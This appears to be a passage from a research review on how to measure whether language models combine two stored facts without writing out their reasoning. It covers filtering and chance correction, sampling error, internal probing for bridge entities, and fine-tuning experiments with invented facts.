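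A difference of about one point hardly matters, but the difference grows when many questions are guessable and the model often gets them right. For example, a model might know the facts for 100 questions, be able to solve 50 of them from a partial question, and answer half of the full questions correctly in both the guessable group and the rest. Dropping only the guessable questions it got right leaves 25 correct out of 75, or 33%. Dropping all the guessable questions leaves 25 correct out of 50, or 50%, which is the model's success rate in either group.

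To estimate how often a model composes, it's better to decide which questions belong in the sample without looking at whether the model got them right, as Balesni and colleagues do. The stricter count would be fair if the aim were a conservative count of proven successes, since a wrong answer can't be a lucky guess and there's no reason to exclude it.

Yang and colleagues apply a similar one-sided rule to replies that mention the bridge entity. They exclude a correct reply such as "1984, United States", but if the model writes the bridge entity and then a wrong answer, they count the case as a failure. Both rules lower the SOCRATES scores somewhat, and neither applied to the comparison dataset, so part of the threefold difference comes from the scoring, though the published averages don't show how much.

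Neither team's rule establishes that a model guessed. A model that says "Einstein" when no year is available may still use 1921 to reach that answer when it can. The prompts also detect only the model's default answer. A prompt with no name in it won't reveal a guess based on a vague impression of the person, such as that someone with a Norwegian name probably has a connection to a Norwegian event.

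### What the filters throw away

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, concludes from the threefold drop that much of the apparent reasoning ability is illusory. That may be right, but the drop would look much the same if the filters had removed many answers reached by real composition.

When two names appear in the same document, a model may or may not have memorized a link between them. The document could be a long list in which the names are hundreds of lines apart. Even if the document connects them, the model could learn from it how to compose facts. That may be what happened when Balesni and colleagues got models to combine new facts from the same training document. Karmim and colleagues trained models that failed on two-hop questions about people whom the text described one fact at a time. But when the text had already combined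 facts about a person, the models could answer new two-hop questions about that person, which memorized answers alone can't easily explain. If large models learn similarly, excluding questions whose names share a document removes many of the cases in which the model could have learned to compose.

Some arithmetic shows how far this could go. The document search removed about 68% of the candidates for SOCRATES. Suppose that a similar share of questions in the unfiltered dataset have head and answer entities that appear together, and that a model truly composes 32% of those and 8% of the rest. Its unfiltered score is

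0.68 × 32% + 0.32 × 8% ≈ 24%,

and its filtered score is 8%. The score drops by a factor of three although the model never used a shortcut.

This is an extreme case, and some of the lost successes surely were shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues suspect that seeing two facts together teaches a model to go straight from the head entity to the answer, which would make their same-document result partly a shortcut. They also think that memorization explains much, though not all, of models' success on real-world two-hop questions without written reasoning, but they say nobody can filter documents reliably enough at the scale of pretraining to determine how much.

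The surviving questions also tend to involve obscure people and institutions, because a famous person appears in so many documents that one of them is likely to mention the answer. Those left in SOCRATES include the Filipino composer Ryan Cayabyab and Nyenrode Business University in the Netherlands. To limit this problem, Yang and colleagues required each single fact's two entities to appear together at least once in Dolma, and discarded facts that every open model in their study got wrong. Even so, the search for shared documents favors obscure head entities, while a strict knowledge check favors famous ones. A study that uses both is left with facts that are well known enough for the model to state, but whose combination nobody has written about.

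For facts in general, the unfiltered score is probably too high and the filtered score may well be too low. The filtered score measures something narrower, which is how often a model combines facts that did not appear together in its training text. This may be more useful for the safety argument about silent reasoning, since a model planning something new would have to combine things that nobody had combined for it.

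### Looking for the bridge entity inside the model

If a model gets from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono by first identifying John Lennon, its internal states may contain some sign of Lennon. In principle, researchers could use such signs to sort correct answers one by one instead of discarding whole classes of questions.

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for these signs in the logit lens's rankings of likely next tokens. They gave Llama 3 3B a range of two-step tasks and studied the cases in which it got both steps and the combination right. Their measure was the highest reciprocal rank that the intermediate entity's first token reached at any layer. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the token comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.1 if it comes tenth.

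In some tasks, the intermediate answer was clearly visible inside the model. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, such as "auténtico" for "bogus", the English opposite ("authentic") appeared in the middle layers. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never became visible, even though the model's answers were right. Most examples resembled one of these two cases, with 82% across all tasks having a reciprocal rank either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

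The model's accuracy on a task was only weakly related to how clear the traces of the intermediate entity were, which could account for just 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks (r² = 0.22). For four other models, r² ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. The figure for Llama 3 3B comes from only 12 tasks, too few to rule out either no relation or a fairly strong one.

A better predictor of the trace was how the model represents the words themselves. A model stores each token as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. For some tasks, a single fixed shift moves the input's point close to the answer's point. The better such a shift worked for a task, the less the intermediate entity tended to appear (r² = 0.65). Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that models solve some two-step tasks step by step and others directly. Their prompts may have encouraged the direct route, because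 most of them gave ten examples of inputs and outputs and never mentioned the relations. Naming the relation in the question, as in "the director of", might well make the intermediate entity appear more often.

A model may also compose facts without leaving a visible trace. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that has a model put its internal states into words, and often recovered the bridge entity from early layers where the logit lens would have missed it. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their own analysis with a version of Patchscopes and got similar results, but they acknowledge that current methods can decode only some of what a model represents. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses a tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, and checks every layer because the bridge entity peaks at different layers in different models and even in different questions.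 Searching one fixed layer would miss many of these peaks, though searching all layers is also more likely to find the name by accident.

The clearest example of a faint trace comes from arithmetic. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks asked DeepSeek V3 for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon. A model is unlikely to have memorized many such sums, so a correct answer almost certainly requires both numbers. Yet when the model answered immediately, the two numbers were only weakly visible, even when the sum was clear. They became much easier to see when the researchers put a row of meaningless dots between the question and the answer, which gave the model more positions to work in. Someone who looked only at the immediate answers might have concluded that the model wasn't using the two numbers.

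Finding a trace of an intermediate result is also weak evidence that the model completed the reasoning. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong after the dots, both numbers were still visible and only the sum was missing. Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity in 46–75% of correct two-hop answers, depending on the model, and nearly as often in wrong ones. For Llama 2 13B, the figures were 49% and 48%, so finding Lennon inside that model barely helps predict whether it will get to Ono. Khandelwal and Pavlick also saw intermediate entities in many wrong answers when they looked at each task separately.

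In two-hop questions, the bridge entity usually becomes readable in an earlier layer than the answer, as expected if the model composes the two facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that this order can reverse in longer chains. In four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first became readable at around layer 4 on average, and the first bridge entity at around layer 6. They suggest that the early layers recall many related entities at once and the later layers pick one out. If so, the order in which entities appear doesn't establish whether the model followed the intermediate steps or skipped them.

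Internal evidence is more useful for groups of questions than for individual ones. In Mistral 7B, Yang and colleagues recovered the bridge entity more often when it was a country, and models compose questions of this type best. This is consistent with these successes involving real composition, but it doesn't show that any particular one does.

Changing a model's internal state and checking whether its answer changes gives stronger evidence of how it reached a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the internal features that represent Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is strong evidence that its answer depended on its representation of the state.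 The method is laborious, and the researchers say that their tools gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, active alongside the path through Texas. This is a problem for any rule that sorts answers into compositions and shortcuts, because this answer was both. Dallas and Austin also appear together in a great many documents, so the search used to build SOCRATES would have removed this question, even though it is one of the best-documented cases of a model composing two facts.

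## Correcting for chance and small samples

Researchers can correct conditional two-hop accuracy for lucky guesses by dropping guessable questions, or by keeping every question and subtracting an estimate of how often guessing alone would succeed. Either way, the result depends on which questions they happened to ask, and some studies ask so few that this matters more than the guessing.

### The correction and its assumptions

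Suppose a model composes the two facts for a share p of the questions and always gets those right. On the rest it guesses, and each guess is right with probability b. Its accuracy is then

a = p + (1 − p) × b,

and solving for p gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

p = (a − b) / (1 − b).

After correction, a model that only guesses scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. With four equally likely answers, the chance accuracy b is 25%, so an accuracy of 40% becomes 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. The compositionality gap grows from 60% to 80% because the correction divides it by 1 − b.

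The derivation assumes that the model either composes a question completely or knows nothing useful about its answer. A model that always ruled out two of the four answers and guessed between the other two would score 50%. The formula would turn this into 33%, though the model never fully worked out a question. The derivation also assumes that every failure is a guess with the same chance of success. A model that fails by naming the bridge entity has no chance of being right, so subtracting b removes correct answers that it got by composing. A model that often fails this way can even get a negative score.

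Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, used the formula to put tasks with different chance levels on one scale. They gave language models a range of small formal problems, with reasoning disabled in the main tests, and counted a problem as solved at a given input size if the corrected accuracy reached 90%.

### Choosing b

One of their tasks shows how much the choice of b can matter. The model reads a string of letters drawn from four different letters and starts at the last one. On each hop, it finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter just after it. The answer is the letter reached after three hops, or "none" if some hop finds no earlier occurrence. There are five possible answers, so uniform guessing would be right 20% of the time. But in strings of eight letters, "none" is correct 68% of the time.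 A model that always answered "none" for these strings would get a corrected score of 60% with b at 20%, and a score of 0 with b at 68%.

Altabaa and colleagues therefore set b to the accuracy of the best constant answer, separately for each task and input size, but leave it at 0 for tasks whose answer is a whole sequence. On one of these, a task about nested brackets, a constant answer would have scored about 25%. Small models that failed on long inputs scored between 20% and 33%, which looks like partial success without a correction.

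Questions about facts add a third candidate for b, which is the model's accuracy on ablated prompts. Suppose there are 100 questions about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of someone's birth, with 20 possible countries, and the most common answer is the United States, which is correct for 25 of them (the numbers are invented). Uniform guessing gives b = 5%, and always giving the most common answer gives 25%. Without the person's name, the ablated prompt is the same for all 100 questions, so at temperature 0 the model gives the same answer every time and can't score above 25%. If it answers "United States", b is 25%. If it asks which year is meant, b is 0, even though it might well guess when the full question names a person it doesn't recognize.

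Basing b on the most common answer makes it the same for every model tested on the same questions. With ablated prompts, one model could get a better corrected score than another just because it refuses incomplete questions more often. The most common answer can be too harsh a baseline, though, because a model may not have learned which answer is most common in a particular dataset. Neither baseline accounts for a direct link between the head entity and the answer. A prompt such as "The spouse of Imagine is" can reveal such a link, but using it to estimate b would also subtract any real composition that the prompt elicits. For questions with thousands of possible answers, such as whom a singer married, b is usually close to zero, so the choice of baseline hardly matters.

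Whichever candidate a study uses, it should calculate b separately for each type of question. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long inputs, has three equally common tasks for which uniform guessing succeeds 50%, 25% and 0.66% of the time, or 25.22% overall. Using the overall figure for every task would give a model that only guessed scores of 33%, 0% and −33%, respectively.

*GraphNIAH* calculates these values from the way it generates questions, so they don't depend on which examples it draws. This is harder for the compositionality gap because the knowledge check changes the mix of answers. Suppose "United States" is the answer to 25% of all the Olympics questions but to 40% of those whose facts the model knows, perhaps because it knows American birth years best. A conditional accuracy of 50% becomes 33% after correction if b is 25%, and 17% if b is 40%. The correction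 should use 40%, because conditional accuracy is measured only on questions that passed the check.

### Correcting only once

Excluding guessable questions and subtracting chance both correct for guessing, so doing both corrects for it twice. In the earlier invented example, excluding the 15 of 100 questions that the model could solve from a partial question left 20 correct out of 85, or 23.5%. If a researcher also corrected for chance with b = 15%, the score would fall to 10%. But b is 0 for the remaining 85 questions, because the researcher has already removed every question that the model could solve from an ablated prompt.

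Subtracting chance from the original 30 out of 100, without excluding any questions, gives (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.85, or 17.6%. This is lower than the 23.5% from exclusion because the formula assumes that the model gives its default guess whenever it fails to compose. Under that assumption, it would have answered all 15 guessable questions correctly, but it missed 5 of them. Exclusion is probably better when a model often abandons a correct default after seeing the full question. Subtraction keeps more questions, which is useful when the sample is small.

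### Two scores close to chance

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on what may be the simplest two-hop question. The prompt gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of one of the second three. All the facts are in the prompt, so the test measures whether a model can combine what it has just read, not whether it can recall facts from training. Guessing among the three years succeeds 33.3% of the time. Allen-Zhu used three years because guessing between two would succeed 50% of the time.

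Only the two 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than guessing, at about 50%. The corrected score is

(0.50 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.25.

A model that scores 50% may be working out only a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest. It could also be working out none, since always eliminating one of the three years and guessing between the other two would give the same score. The other models stayed within 5 points of guessing, a corrected score of at most about 7%. Every model scored at least 99% when a similarly short prompt stated the requested birth year directly, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the extra hop. With 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, the two larger transformers lost most of their advantage.

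Chance also affects how to interpret the 47% failure rate that Yu and colleagues report for DeepHermes on pairs of historical events. The sample questions name both events, for instance by asking whether the discovery of penicillin or the end of the First World War came first, so a guess is right half the time. Correcting for this lowers DeepHermes's accuracy from 53% (10 of 19) to 5% and Qwen2.5's from 88% (22 of 25) to 76%. Qwen3 stays at 100%.

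The coin-toss comparison holds only if DeepHermes always picked one of the two events. Replying that the evidence was insufficient counts as a failure, so in the extreme case it could have earned the same raw score by abstaining nine times and composing correctly the other ten. Reporting abstentions separately would distinguish a model that guesses from one that composes but often declines to answer.

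### Comparing losses

Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the right answer first. A model starting to learn to compose might raise the probability of the right answer from 2% to 6% and still give a wrong answer a higher probability. Balesni and colleagues looked for such partial learning by measuring the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to an answer, so a lower loss means a higher probability.

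A loss is hard to interpret without a baseline, because it falls as soon as the model learns what answers look like. For example, a model that has learned that the answers are cities from a certain list will give each of them a higher probability, whatever the question. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the test questions. Learning the list of cities lowers both losses equally, so a difference between them can only come from something that connects a question to its own answer.

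Suppose a model choosing among 50 cities gives the right one a probability of 6%, one wrong one 10%, and each of the others 1.75%. Its accuracy is 0% because its top choice is wrong. But its loss is −ln(0.06) ≈ 2.8 on correct answers and about 4.0 on shuffled ones, so it has clearly learned something about which city goes with which question. When Balesni and colleagues made this comparison for invented facts that their models had learned separately, the two losses were nearly identical, so the models were unlikely to have been close to answering correctly.

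The method needs access to the probability of any chosen answer, so Balesni and colleagues could plot the losses for the two open models they trained but not for GPT-4o. Researchers should shuffle answers only among questions of the same type. If a country could be assigned to a question about a year, the model would beat the baseline just by distinguishing answer types. With real facts, a lower loss on correct answers can also come from a shortcut. And unlike a chance-corrected accuracy, a difference in loss can't be converted into the share of questions that the model composed. A single correct answer with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the total loss, about as much as five correct answers at 6% each.

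### Sampling error

All of these figures are estimates from a limited set of questions. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote 20 two-hop questions to study which neurons affect the answers, and first checked how well three small models could answer them:

| Model | First hop | Second hop | Two-hop, first phrasing | Two-hop, second phrasing | All four correct |
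|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 20 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 20 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 | 20 | 11 | 11 | 9 |

Qwen3 knew every fact and composed 12 of 20 questions in the first phrasing, so its measured gap is 40%. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for small sets of right-or-wrong answers, after comparing several methods on simulated and real evaluation data. For k correct answers out of n, with r = k/n, the formula (which *CogniLoad* (2025) uses for its error bars) is

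[r + z²/(2n) ± z × √((r(1 − r) + z²/(4n)) / n)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 out of 20, it runs from 39% to 78%. Qwen3's true gap on questions like these could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 61%, and the difference between 11 and 12 correct answers says nothing about which model composes better.

Wording adds another kind of uncertainty. With the second phrasing, Qwen3 answered two more questions correctly, which lowers its gap from 40% to 30%. Gemma answered 11 correctly with each phrasing, but only nine of those were the same questions. It lost two and gained two, so the change of wording reversed its result on 4 of the 20 questions. Results from a single phrasing don't show this variation, even with a confidence interval.

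The interval doesn't cover systematic errors either. For example, Yavuz asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, and a model could answer "Paris" simply because the tower is there. More questions of this kind would narrow the interval around a number that is too high. Subtracting chance wouldn't help much, because the models' typical mistake was to name the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set, rather than to guess a capital at random.

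Chance correction also widens the interval by a factor of 1 / (1 − b). Allen-Zhu used 1,000 questions for each length of background text, so a score of 50% has an interval of about 47% to 53% before the correction and 20% to 30% after it. For DeepHermes, 10 out of 19 gives an interval of 32% to 73% before the correction and −37% to 45% after it. The DeepHermes result is therefore compatible with both pure guessing and a model that composes almost half of the time.

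Keeping only the questions whose single facts a model knows reduces the sample. Yu and colleagues started with 30 questions about pairs of events, and their two checks left between 17 and 25 for the three models. In Yavuz's study, the models knew almost every fact, but the neuron experiments also required a correct and fairly confident two-hop answer. This left 11, 11 and 10 questions, of which only 7 were common to all three models. In each model, changing 12 chosen neurons made the model prefer the bridge entity over the correct answer on 6 of those 7. With so few questions, the confidence interval for that rate runs from 49% to 97%.

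To estimate a conditional accuracy near 50% to within 5 points either way, a study needs about 385 questions for which the model knows both facts. Finding them takes about 430 candidate questions if the model knows both facts for 90% of the candidates, and more than 1,900 if it knows both for only 20%. If the model has a one in three chance of guessing correctly, the study needs 2.25 times as many questions to get the same precision after correcting for chance.

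Even these numbers hold only if the questions are independent. Yu and colleagues built one set of 360 questions from 113 facts, so if each question uses at least two facts, the average fact appears in more than six questions. A model that is slightly wrong about one date could then fail several questions, and the usual formula would make the interval too narrow.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 guide to these methods, noted that few question-and-answer evaluations reported any error bars. Even on a few thousand questions, a 2-point difference between models is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models. A comparison is more precise if both models answer the same questions, because the researcher can then look only at the questions where one succeeds and the other fails. But each model passes the knowledge check on a different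 set of questions, which partly undoes this advantage. The smallest models usually pass on the fewest questions, so a trend with model size tends to have the widest intervals at its low end.

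## Teaching invented facts to control what the model knows

Researchers can avoid both the shortage of usable questions and the risk of memorized answers by teaching a model invented facts. They train it on the single facts, confirm that it recalls them, and then ask two-hop questions about them. No earlier text mentions the invented people, so the model can't have already learned to link them to the answers. Because the model knows nearly every fact, raw accuracy and conditional two-hop accuracy are almost equal, and checking its knowledge doesn't skew the sample towards famous facts. However, the model learns these facts in an unusual way, which may affect whether it can combine them.

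### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. For 450 of the pairs, the training data contained both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with a chain of thought, to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243 pairs, the data contained only the single facts. Each fact and each two-hop answer appeared in 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 questions and answers. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data, then asked them two-hop questions about the 243 pairs, such as where Russ's spouse was born.

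All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. The recall test reused questions from the training data, so on its own it might only show that the models had memorized sentences. But the models also did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, so they could evidently use the facts.

Without written reasoning, accuracy stayed at chance in all four models. The researchers let the two open models choose only among answers that occurred in the test, so if all 243 cities were different, a guess would be right about 0.4% of the time. The loss was also no lower on correct answers than on shuffled ones. A model that got none of the 243 right could still have a true success rate as high as 1.6%, which would leave a compositionality gap of more than 98%.

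The team then tested two possible causes on Llama. A model's layers run in a fixed order, so it can't look up Hay's birthplace if that fact is stored in an earlier layer than the one about Russ's marriage. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. To enforce the right order, the researchers trained the first facts into the lower layers only and the second facts into higher ones, and accuracy still didn't improve. They also added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity internally when it read a two-hop question. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

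Putting both facts of a pair in the same training document helped, though possibly by teaching the model a shortcut. Llama did worse when facts about three other couples separated the two facts it needed. With ten couples in between, accuracy fell to chance, but the loss was still lower than on shuffled answers.

### One invented fact and one natural fact

In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 17 sets of about 20 facts, each linking a fictional person to a real thing. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked the model 63 types of question about the real things, such as who created her favorite language. The answer is Martin Odersky, and the model could only have learned from its original training that he created Scala.

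Latent accuracy averaged about 20%, and the loss fell well below the loss on shuffled answers. No text connects Hassan-Virtanen with Odersky, so it's hard to see how the model could beat chance without combining the two facts. This result is among the clearest evidence that an ordinary language model can compose facts without writing out the intermediate step.

The 20% average accuracy includes questions whose second fact Llama didn't know, so it doesn't imply a compositionality gap of 80%. Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts but correctly answered only about 65% of the questions about the real things, such as who created Scala. Dividing 20% by 65% gives a rough estimate of 31% for the conditional accuracy and 69% for the gap.

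One problem is that the division assumes the model never gets a two-hop question right when it lacks the second fact. Using the earlier notation, where a is raw accuracy, k is the share of questions with both facts known, and c and u are the success rates on known and unknown questions,

c = (a − (1 − k) × u) / k.

With a = 0.20, k = 0.65 and u = 0, this gives c = 31%. But the model again chose only among answers that occurred in the test. If there were 20 such answers, a guess would be right 5% of the time, and c would be 28%.

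The other problem is that accuracy varied widely between types of question. Suppose, as an invented example, that there were two equally large types. The model gets 90% of the second facts right for one type and answers 36% of its two-hop questions correctly. For the other type, the figures are 40% and 4%. The averages are again 65% and 20%, but conditional accuracy is 40% for the first type and 10% for the second, which averages 25%, not 31%. To get a proper figure, one would have to check the second fact for each question and count only the questions where the model gets that fact right.

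*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* repeated this experiment with 18 sets and 1,380 questions. Llama 3 8B answered 17% of the two-hop questions correctly, and 67% when the question named the real entity. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 11% and 66%. The study describes the 17% as a failure to repair, whereas Balesni and colleagues present a very similar number as proof that latent reasoning exists. Both interpretations are reasonable, since a model can have an ability and still use it unreliably.

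### Invented people from the start of training

Karmim and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, rather than fine-tuning new facts into a model that had already learned most of what it knew. They extended a method that Allen-Zhu and Li introduced in 2023, in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*. In that work, a model could memorize biographies almost perfectly and still answer practically no questions about people outside its fine-tuning data. Varying the biographies helped, so Karmim and colleagues wrote five versions of each, with the facts in different orders.

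Every person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. A typical two-hop question was about the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers divided the people into an exposed half and a held-out half, and each person's friend and enemy came from the same half as that person. The training text included single facts about everyone, but it could include two-hop statements, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford," only about the exposed half. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed people.

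The accuracies reported above for held-out people, 97% on one-hop questions and about 1% on two-hop questions, come from a model whose training text contained no two-hop statements. Adding two-hop statements about the exposed half, in any of eight combinations of formats, never raised two-hop accuracy for held-out people above 2%, but two-hop accuracy reached 76% for exposed people who hadn't appeared in the fine-tuning questions.

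Some formats also damaged recall. In one of them, one-hop accuracy for held-out people fell to 37%, so a low two-hop score there could simply reflect missing knowledge. The researchers therefore also reported two-hop accuracy for only those questions where the model had both facts right. Four of the formats gave these results:

| Two-hop statements in the training text | Exposed people, all questions | Exposed people, both facts known | Held-out people, both facts known |
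|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that don't name the friend | 54% | 49% | 0% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Database-style entries that don't name the friend | 71% | 51% | 0% |
| Sentences and entries, with and without the name | 76% | 60% | 0% |

The last column confirms that missing facts don't explain the failure for held-out people. The two middle columns are more surprising, because conditional accuracy is lower than raw accuracy, and knowing both facts should normally make it higher. If both columns cover the same questions, the model in the last row must have correctly answered more than 76% of the questions for which it had missed one of the facts.

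This would make sense if the model had memorized the two-hop statements. The researchers kept questions about some people out of fine-tuning, but the earlier training text apparently included two-hop statements about them. A model that had read where Marcus Halloway's friend was born could repeat it without knowing who the friend was. Sentences that named the friend, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", didn't help at all. So memorization may explain much of the 76%, and Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

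The team also compared models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters. One-hop accuracy for held-out people was 93–94%, and two-hop accuracy was 1% at every size. A sixfold increase in size therefore did not improve two-hop accuracy, but even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

### Why a model may recall a fact but not use it

The small transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained failed in a similar way. It learned 40,000 single facts, of which 95% could also appear in two-hop training examples and 5% appeared only on their own. After very long training, the model could use a fact from the 5% group as the first step of a new two-hop question, but not as the second. Their explanation, as described earlier, is that the upper layers learn to output such a fact but not to look it up. In the example about Russ's spouse, these layers would never have been trained to get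 from Hay to Showing.

To test this, the researchers stopped the upper layers from reading the earlier position in the question that identifies the entity. Answers about single facts barely changed, while accuracy on two-hop questions dropped almost to zero. They also gave the upper layers extra training on facts from the 5% group, presented in the internal form these layers receive during a two-hop question. Accuracy on the questions the model had been failing rose substantially, although the extra training included no two-hop examples that used these facts.

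This account fits both experiments by Balesni and colleagues. In the fully invented one, the birthplaces in the 243 test pairs had never served as a second step. In the one about Scala, the invented fact came first and the natural fact second, and the original training text may well have used the natural fact as a second step. If this account is right, models should fail when the natural fact comes first and the invented fact second. For example, a model taught an invented fact about Martin Odersky's favorite dish should fail to name the favorite dish of Scala's creator. Balesni and colleagues did not test this prediction, because the first fact was invented in both experiments.

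### Could artificial training cause the failure?

A model may not use a fact learned from a few dozen similar sentences in the same way as one learned from thousands of different documents. If so, it could fail to compose invented facts even though it composes natural ones quite well, and the experiment would understate its ability. Balesni and colleagues raise this objection and reply that they used 30 wordings, that the models could reason about the facts in writing, and that other known weaknesses appear with both pretrained and fine-tuned facts. One is the reversal curse, where a model that has learned "A is B" can't infer "B is A". Preliminary tests also suggested that learning rates, the number of training passes and rewording didn't explain why models failed on invented pairs but succeeded on mixed ones.

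Fairly strong evidence now supports the objection, at least for facts learned by fine-tuning. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tested models on 213 chains of facts before and after fine-tuning changed a fact that a later step depended on, such as a person's country of citizenship. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 51–54% of the original questions correctly, but only 30% after the change. The later facts had not changed, so the models still had what they needed for those steps. Two problems that don't arise with invented people may make the effect look larger than it is. The old country can interfere with the new one, and shortcuts may have helped the models with the original questions.

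The study's repair is better evidence. It adds a training objective that makes a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" produce nearly the same internal state as the country's name. This raised accuracy on the 213 chains to 62–71%. On the test with invented people and real entities, Llama's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the entity. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore hidden much of what the model could do. The repair used no two-hop questions, but it needs an entity that the model already knows, so the study doesn't establish whether the repair would work for pairs like Russ and Hay.

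Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found a similar problem with real but obscure facts from biomedical and academic databases. They fine-tuned six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which then recalled 97–100% of the facts but answered only 5–18% of the two-hop questions. Copying the model's internal representation of the head entity from one layer to another raised this to 18–54%. These figures use the layers that worked best, so they show what might be possible rather than what a practical method would achieve. Some of the gain came simply from disturbing the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, copying a representation from an unrelated fact raised accuracy from 12% to 19%, compared with 50% for the right one. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy only to 39%, so the facts were hard to use even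 then.

For small models trained from scratch, the format of the training text can determine whether they learn to combine facts. Venuto and Venuto trained a transformer much like the one in Zhang and colleagues' study, but showed it each single fact a second time, with a placeholder that moved the relation to the position it would have as the second hop. The model then learned to combine even facts that had never appeared in a two-hop example. It still needed two-hop examples for other facts, and those facts also had to appear in the new format. Ordinary text probably uses facts in many positions, so a large model may get some of this practice from it.

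The training objective also matters. Many controlled studies train a model to predict only the answer, while language models normally learn to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared the two objectives in models with about 3 to 7 million parameters. The test questions were about entities that had never been the bridge in a two-hop training example. A standard eight-layer transformer answered at most 1.2% of them under either objective. One modified design answered nearly all of them when trained to predict only answers, but almost none when trained to predict every token. Training only on answers can therefore make a proposed remedy look better than it would be in a real language model.

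Models can't always use natural facts either. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters arbitrary labels based on facts they already knew. A model might learn that the label for Paris is "crab", along with labels for other places, without being told that every European place gets the same label. The researchers then asked for Munich's label. Across 70 relations, a model's recall of the original facts predicted its success less well than how easily a linear classifier could read those facts from its internal states. The study didn't test two-hop questions, but it suggests that the gap between recalling a fact and using it isn't just a side effect of teaching invented facts.

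### What the results say about larger models

A success with invented facts is easier to generalize from than a failure. Llama 3 8B named the creator of a fictional person's favorite language more often than chance, which shows that such models are capable of latent composition. GPT-4o's failure on Russ and Hay may be due to the model or to the way it learned about them. The experiments show that near-perfect recall is not enough for composition, and that where and in what form a model encountered a fact can matter a great deal.

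Experiments with invented facts can't estimate the gap for natural facts in a large model. Karmim and colleagues argue that extra parameters can't replace missing training examples. That may be true of their held-out people, but a large model's training text routinely combines facts about real people, and nobody knows how much this helps the model combine facts about people the text describes less fully.

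There is also little evidence on how results with invented facts change with model size. Balesni and colleagues tested mixed pairs on only one model, and they say it remains unclear how latent reasoning scales. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Qwen2.5's accuracy on chains with a fine-tuned fact rose from 30% at 7 billion parameters to 38% at 14 billion. With the repair, it rose from 71% to 78%. The larger size therefore added 7 or 8 points, while changing how the model learned the fact added about 40 at either size. A study of scale would have to make sure that larger models don't do better merely because fine-tuning stores facts in them in a more usable form.

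## Comparing with written reasoning and with facts in the prompt

A model that answers both single-fact questions correctly may be marked wrong on the two-hop question because it failed at silent composition, because the question is ambiguous, or because the grader rejected a correct answer. Researchers can look for the last two problems by asking the same question under easier conditions. They can let the model write out a chain of thought before it answers, or state the facts in the prompt so that it doesn't have to recall them.

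### Which failures disappear with written reasoning

The invented model from the first section knew both facts for 60 questions and gave the correct latent answer to 24 of them. Suppose it now answers the same 60 questions with a chain of thought:

| | Correct with CoT | Wrong with CoT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent answer correct | 23 | 1 | 24 |
| Latent answer wrong | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

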